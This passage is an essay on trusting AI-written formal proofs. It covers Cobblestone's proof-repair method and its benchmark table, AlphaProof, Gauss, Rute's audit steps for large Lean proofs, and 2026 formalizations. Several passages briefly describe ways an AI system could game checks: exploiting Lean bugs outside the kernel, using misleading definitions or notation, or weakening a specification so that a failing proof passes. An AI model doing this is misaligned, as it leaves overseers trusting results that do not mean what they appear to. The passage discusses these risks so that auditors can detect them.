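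Tanswell and Berg quote Ringer in support of autoformalization, but the quoted passage is about theorems that people have already stated. The following reply for that case is inferred from Ringer's three conditions and is not Ringer's own. It doesn't matter what the model has learned in place of addition, because the kernel applies the same definition of addition on every line, including line 1389, and a proof that needs 2 + 2 to be 5 fails there. No person has to search the proof for errors. A circular proof also fails, because a proof can use only results that the proof assistant has already accepted. An extra axiom appears in the list of axioms.

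The objection is much stronger when a model also translates the theorem. But Ringer's first condition may not hold in that case, so the two sides largely agree on this point. Tanswell and Berg acknowledge in a footnote that some systems check a proof against a particular theorem, but warn that a translation could still make both the theorem and the proof trivial, as the false version of Goldbach's conjecture does.

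A person can catch such an error by reading the formal statement and the definitions behind it, without reading the proof. This would also expose a theorem that somebody had swapped in with a hidden instruction. It is less work than checking everything, but the left leaves example shows that two or three lines can be enough to mislead. The point about vigilance still applies, because someone who has approved hundreds of faithful translations will probably read the next one less carefully. Researchers have since addressed part of this problem by developing procedures for auditing large AI-written proofs.

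Tanswell and Berg are also right that a rejection proves little. A user who follows Ringer's approach tries again after a rejection, but a journal that used an autoformalizer to turn down papers could reject correct work.

It is less clear that a checked proof of a well-understood statement falls short of mathematical justification. Tanswell and Berg say that using a machine changes the kind of justification because someone could subvert the machine. That objection would apply equally to formal proofs written by people, such as Georges Gonthier's formalization of the four color theorem, since a kernel checks those too. Tanswell and Berg also accept that the mere possibility of error can't disqualify a proof, since hardly any proof would then qualify.

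Their stronger point is that a kernel can confirm a model's proof without anyone learning why the theorem is true. Similarly, a computer search has shown that a standard Sudoku puzzle needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution, but nothing in the search explains why the number is 17. Ringer's argument gives people a reason to believe the theorem, but they would still have to work out the explanation.

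## 2025 to 2026: stronger provers, and proofs too large to read

Baldur generated complete proofs without access to the proof state, while search-based tools used the proof state at every step but had no overall plan. *Cobblestone*, which Ringer wrote with Saketh Ram Kasibatla, Emily First and others, combines the two approaches. It is based on the idea that a failed proof often contains parts that work. The paper first appeared in 2024, and its final version came out in April 2026.

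### How Cobblestone reuses failed proofs

Given a theorem in Coq, Cobblestone works as follows:

1. It tries CoqHammer, a hammer for Coq.
2. If that fails, it asks a general language model, usually GPT-4, for four complete proofs. The prompts contain the proof state and the definitions of the terms involved, much as Zhang and colleagues had recommended. Two of the four also list earlier theorems from the same file, and two have the model reason in words first.
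3. If none of the four works, Cobblestone looks for the parts that do. Coq normally stops at the first error and never reaches what comes after it. Cobblestone replaces the failing step and the rest of that branch with `admit`, a command that skips a goal, and goes on to the next branch.
4. It starts again from step 1 on each goal it skipped, then assembles the pieces. The finished proof contains no `admit`, and Coq checks it like any other.

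The paper's example comes from a verified program for coloring graphs. The program keeps a table of each node's neighbors. The function adj(g, j) looks up node j in graph g and returns its set of neighbors, or the empty set if j has no entry. The theorem is:

> If i is in adj(g, j), then the table has an entry v for j, and i is in v.

CoqHammer failed to prove this. GPT-4 proposed taking v = adj(g, j), which left two goals: that the table's entry for j is adj(g, j), and that i is in adj(g, j). The plan was sound, but GPT-4's proofs of both goals were wrong. CoqHammer could prove that i is in adj(g, j), since the theorem assumes it. For the other goal, a new GPT-4 attempt replaced `adj` with its definition and then made a mistake. Cobblestone kept the replacement, and CoqHammer finished the proof of that goal. Since adj(g, j) contains i, it isn't empty, so the lookup must have found an entry.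 The final proof combines pieces of two failed attempts with two calls to CoqHammer.

Ringer and their co-authors tested Cobblestone on 100 random theorems from each of four sources. One was CoqGym, which GPT-4 may have seen in training. The other three began after GPT-4's training data ended: the graph-coloring program (coq-wigderson), a library of logic and algebra (PnVRocqLib), and a project on the "busy beaver" problem, which concerns how long small programs can run before stopping (coq-bb5).

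| Tool | CoqGym | coq-wigderson | PnVRocqLib | coq-bb5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbot9001 | 17% | 10% | 12% | 23% |
| CoqHammer | 30% | 27% | 23% | 27% |
| GPT-4, 20 complete proofs | 25% | 19% | 25% | 31% |
| PALM, 15 runs | 52% | 30% | 35% | 41% |
| Cobblestone | 48% | 38% | 44% | 43% |
| All tools tested, combined | 63% | 48% | 59% | 61% |

PALM is another tool that repairs proofs from a language model. A single run uses far less text from the model than Cobblestone does, so the researchers ran it 15 times to make the comparison fair. PALM then proved more theorems than Cobblestone on CoqGym and fewer on the other three sets. With only 100 theorems in each set, gaps of two or four points could easily be due to chance. The tools differ more clearly in which theorems they prove. Across all 400, Cobblestone alone proved 47, PALM alone proved 32, and both proved 126.

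Much of Cobblestone's success came from using CoqHammer. Without it, Cobblestone proved 25% of the CoqGym theorems, the same as GPT-4 by itself. But running the two tools separately and counting a success by either gave only 38%, ten points less than the full system, probably because CoqHammer cannot do induction. In more than a third of the successful proofs that split a goal, Cobblestone split it by induction, leaving pieces that a hammer could handle. Repeating the procedure on the remaining goals mattered less on CoqGym, where 44 of the 48 successes needed only one round.

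A run cost $1.25 and took about 15 minutes on average, and successful runs were much cheaper. Ringer and their co-authors also simulated an expert's help by taking the relevant lemmas, and sometimes the first split, from the human proof. Combined with the unaided version's results, this raised the totals to 58% on CoqGym and 55% on coq-wigderson. These totals are a best case, because a real user would not have a finished proof to consult.

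Cobblestone proved a smaller share of theorems about software (39%) than about mathematics (46%). It also had trouble with long proofs and with proofs that make progress without splitting the goal. GPT-4 was an old model by the time the final paper appeared, so the percentages are a poor guide to what is possible now. The method doesn't depend on any particular model.

Ringer also co-wrote two related papers in 2025. *QEDCartographer* went back to searching one tactic at a time, but estimated how far each proof state was from a finished proof. It learned to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. It proved 21.4% of CoqGym's test theorems, compared with about 20% for Proverbot9001, and its proofs were shorter. *HybridProver*, which was closer to Cobblestone, generated whole proofs in Isabelle, reduced the failed ones to outlines,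 and had a second model fill in the missing steps. It proved 59.4% of the problems in miniF2F, a benchmark based largely on mathematics competitions.

### AlphaProof and the uses of a bad translation

Google DeepMind applied reinforcement learning on a far larger scale in AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how promising each proof state is, and a tree search uses both to look for a proof. AlphaProof then learns from the proofs that Lean accepts. To create practice problems, DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million formal statements. When a problem was very hard, AlphaProof also generated variations on it and trained on those before trying again. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A separate geometry system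 solved a fourth, and their combined score was at silver-medal level.

Many of the 80 million statements were probably poor translations, but this did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could still learn from a valid proof of the wrong statement. At the Olympiad such a proof would have been useless, so people translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof therefore worked on theorems that somebody had already stated, and Ringer had said an unreliable model was good enough for that case.

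Ringer wrote a commentary on AlphaProof for *Nature* in November 2025. Earlier that year, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Ringer and colleagues published *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* at the machine learning conference ICML. They argued that "artificial general intelligence" has no agreed meaning, so making it the goal creates a false impression of consensus and encourages bad science. They wanted researchers to name specific goals and to let more disciplines and communities help choose them. A tool that proves stated theorems has a specific goal, and people can tell whether it has succeeded, though the paper isn't about theorem proving.

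### Gauss and the question of what to read

In September 2025 the company Math Inc. announced that its system Gauss had written a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem. This completed a challenge that the mathematicians Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao had set in January 2024, as Lichtman explained in *Gauss* (2025), the abstract of a talk. The theorem concerns a function ψ(x), which adds up log p for every power of a prime p that is no larger than x. The ordinary prime number theorem says that ψ(x)/x approaches 1. The strong form also limits the error. For some positive constants c and C, and all large enough x,

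> |ψ(x) − x| ≤ C · x · e^(−c√(log x)).

The proof was about 25,000 lines long, with over 1,000 theorems and definitions, according to the company's announcement, which the forum user skybrian quoted in *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization*. The work took three weeks.

Ringer and Jason Rute briefly discussed on X how anyone could verify a large AI-written proof. Rute (2025) took up the question in *Checking large AI generated projects*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum. The proposals below come from the forum discussion and are not Ringer's.

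The usual check has three parts: Lean should accept the proof, the proof should use only Lean's three standard axioms, and a program called lean4checker should accept it too. Lean4checker runs the stored proof terms through the kernel again, which can catch cases where other parts of Lean added something without a proper check.

Rute thought this left several questions open. Somebody still has to know that the statement is correct. An AI system might also exploit a bug in Lean outside the kernel, and lean4checker would miss many such tricks. And the statement might not mean what it appears to mean. If a faulty definition made ψ(x) equal to x, the error would be zero and the strong prime number theorem would be trivially true. Lean also lets users define their own notation. If a file made < stand for "less than or equal to", a reader could easily mistake a weak theorem for a strong one.

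After some discussion, Rute proposed a five-step audit:

1. Trace the main theorem back through all the definitions it uses.
2. Create a template project that contains only that theorem and those definitions, with `sorry` in place of any proofs.
3. Have a person inspect the template.
4. Run lean4checker on the complete project.
5. Use a tool such as SafeVerify to compare the template with the final version.

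SafeVerify, then a community project, compares a reference statement with a finished proof to check that the theorem is the same in both and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms. At the time it handled only single files and did not check anything they imported, so Rute also wanted lean4checker to recheck the whole project.

With the audit, people don't have to read the proof, but the third step still depends on their judgment. For Gauss's theorem this was fairly easy, because the statement used only one definition from outside Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Rute asked whether people could trust even Mathlib's definitions blindly. He suggested tracing them back to common definitions with many theorems about them already, or proving small theorems to check that a definition means what it should, as an earlier Lean project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, had done. An AI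 system can write the proofs of these small theorems, since the kernel checks them too.

Ringer's left-leaves example shows how this helps. In Node(2, Node(3, 4)), the 3 is a left leaf and the 4 is not. The first definition fails on the 3 and the second fails on the 4, so trying to prove these two facts would have exposed both mistakes before anyone wrote a program. Theorems that only the intended definition can satisfy are better still, but they are harder to find.

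Rute also pointed out that the strong prime number theorem was about a century old. Nobody would have doubted the theorem if Gauss's proof had turned out to be wrong. People planned to clean up the proof and add it to an existing project. Rute expected human review to become a bottleneck as such proofs grew more common.

### From thousands of lines to millions

They grew quickly. The first three figures below are from Math Inc.'s *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026).

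| Theorem | Date | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem of de Bruijn | June 2025 | 3,500 |
| Strong prime number theorem | September 2025 | 25,000 |
| Sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions | February 2026 | about 200,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | August 2026 | 13 million |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | 17 million |

Line counts are a crude measure. The sphere packing total includes about 70,000 lines that existed before Gauss began the 24-dimensional case, which it formalized in two weeks from the original paper. A program generated about 2.5 million lines of the Fermat proof as boilerplate. But even the smaller figure for Fermat is more than 400 times the length of the proof that prompted Rute's questions.

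Ringer's *Nature* commentary came before the last three proofs in the table, so applying their argument to these cases is an inference.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians have accepted a proof since the 1990s, so Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the new part as the verification, which its model Claude completed largely on its own in 11 days. The formal proof contains 29,511 theorems. According to Anthropic, it uses only the three standard axioms, and two external checkers accepted it. Comparator does much the same job as SafeVerify, and nanoda is a separate implementation of Lean's kernel. Together they cover the last two steps of Rute's audit.

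The Riemann hypothesis had no earlier proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it, and published the Lean proof with a four-page note. As Pagel wrote in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), nobody has read the proof's 17 million lines. Alpöge estimated that a version for human readers would exceed 250,000 pages. People's confidence in the result therefore depends on Lean's check and on the hypothesis being stated correctly.

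Fortunately, the statement is short. Mathlib already contained a version of it, which says:

> For every complex number s other than 1, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Even this statement needs some care at s = 1. The zeta function ζ has no value there, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input, so Mathlib gives it an arbitrary one. The statement excludes s = 1 so that this value doesn't affect it.

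A reader also has to know that Mathlib's ζ really is the Riemann zeta function. The small theorems that Rute recommended work very well for this. Mathlib contains proofs that ζ(s) equals the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that ζ is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties away from 1. Someone who reads these few lines and confirms that the 17-million-line archive proves this same statement knows what the archive establishes without reading the rest.

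But they won't know why the hypothesis is true. Pagel expects the archive to contain new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where they are. Many AI results also come without a Lean proof. Pagel says just under half of the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI released in 2026 had one. For the others, Ringer's argument gives no reason to trust the model.

### Software has no standard statement

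The second large case of 2026 is about software. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with a partner, Theorem, in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. By comparison, verifying seL4 alone had taken around 20 person-years.

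One result is about a library for chips that use RISC-V, an open processor design. It shows that test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size when run in a single thread. This guarantee is useful, but somebody had to choose to rule out memory errors and set the size limit. The theorem doesn't cover longer inputs, multiple threads, or whether the library computes the right answers.

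Mathematicians have agreed for more than a century on what the Riemann hypothesis says, and many of them can check a single formal version of it. There is no comparable agreement on what it means for a software library to be secure. Each of the 123 libraries needs its own properties and limits, and far fewer people will look at them. In the discussion that Rute started, Tyler Josephson, who was preparing a large formalization of scientific results, raised a similar concern about science, which needs many definitions that Mathlib lacks and has a less precise literature than mathematics.

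Proof engineers have another objection. Before proving anything about a C or Python program, somebody has to describe the program inside the proof assistant, and that description can be wrong. A language model might replace complicated code with a simpler version and prove that the simpler version works, even though the bugs were in the complicated parts. It might also assume that the program always finishes. Even an accurate description can be hard to prove things about.

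The best reply is to write the software in Lean from the start. People then run the same program they proved things about, and the main thing left to trust is the compiler. This is a good option for new software, but much existing code is in other languages, and most programmers will probably keep using them. For that code, engineers can run the original and its formal description on the same inputs and compare the results. This catches many mistakes but, like any testing, can miss others.

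AI may do more to help with maintenance. If a model can easily write a new proof whenever the program changes, nobody has to repair the old one, and the kernel checks the replacement just as strictly. People would mainly have to maintain the specification and the formal description. How much work this saves will depend on how often those change too. The Coq users in Ringer's REPLica study often responded to a broken proof by changing something above it, such as a specification. A model allowed to do the same could make a failing proof pass by weakening the theorem, so a person would have to approve any change to the specification.
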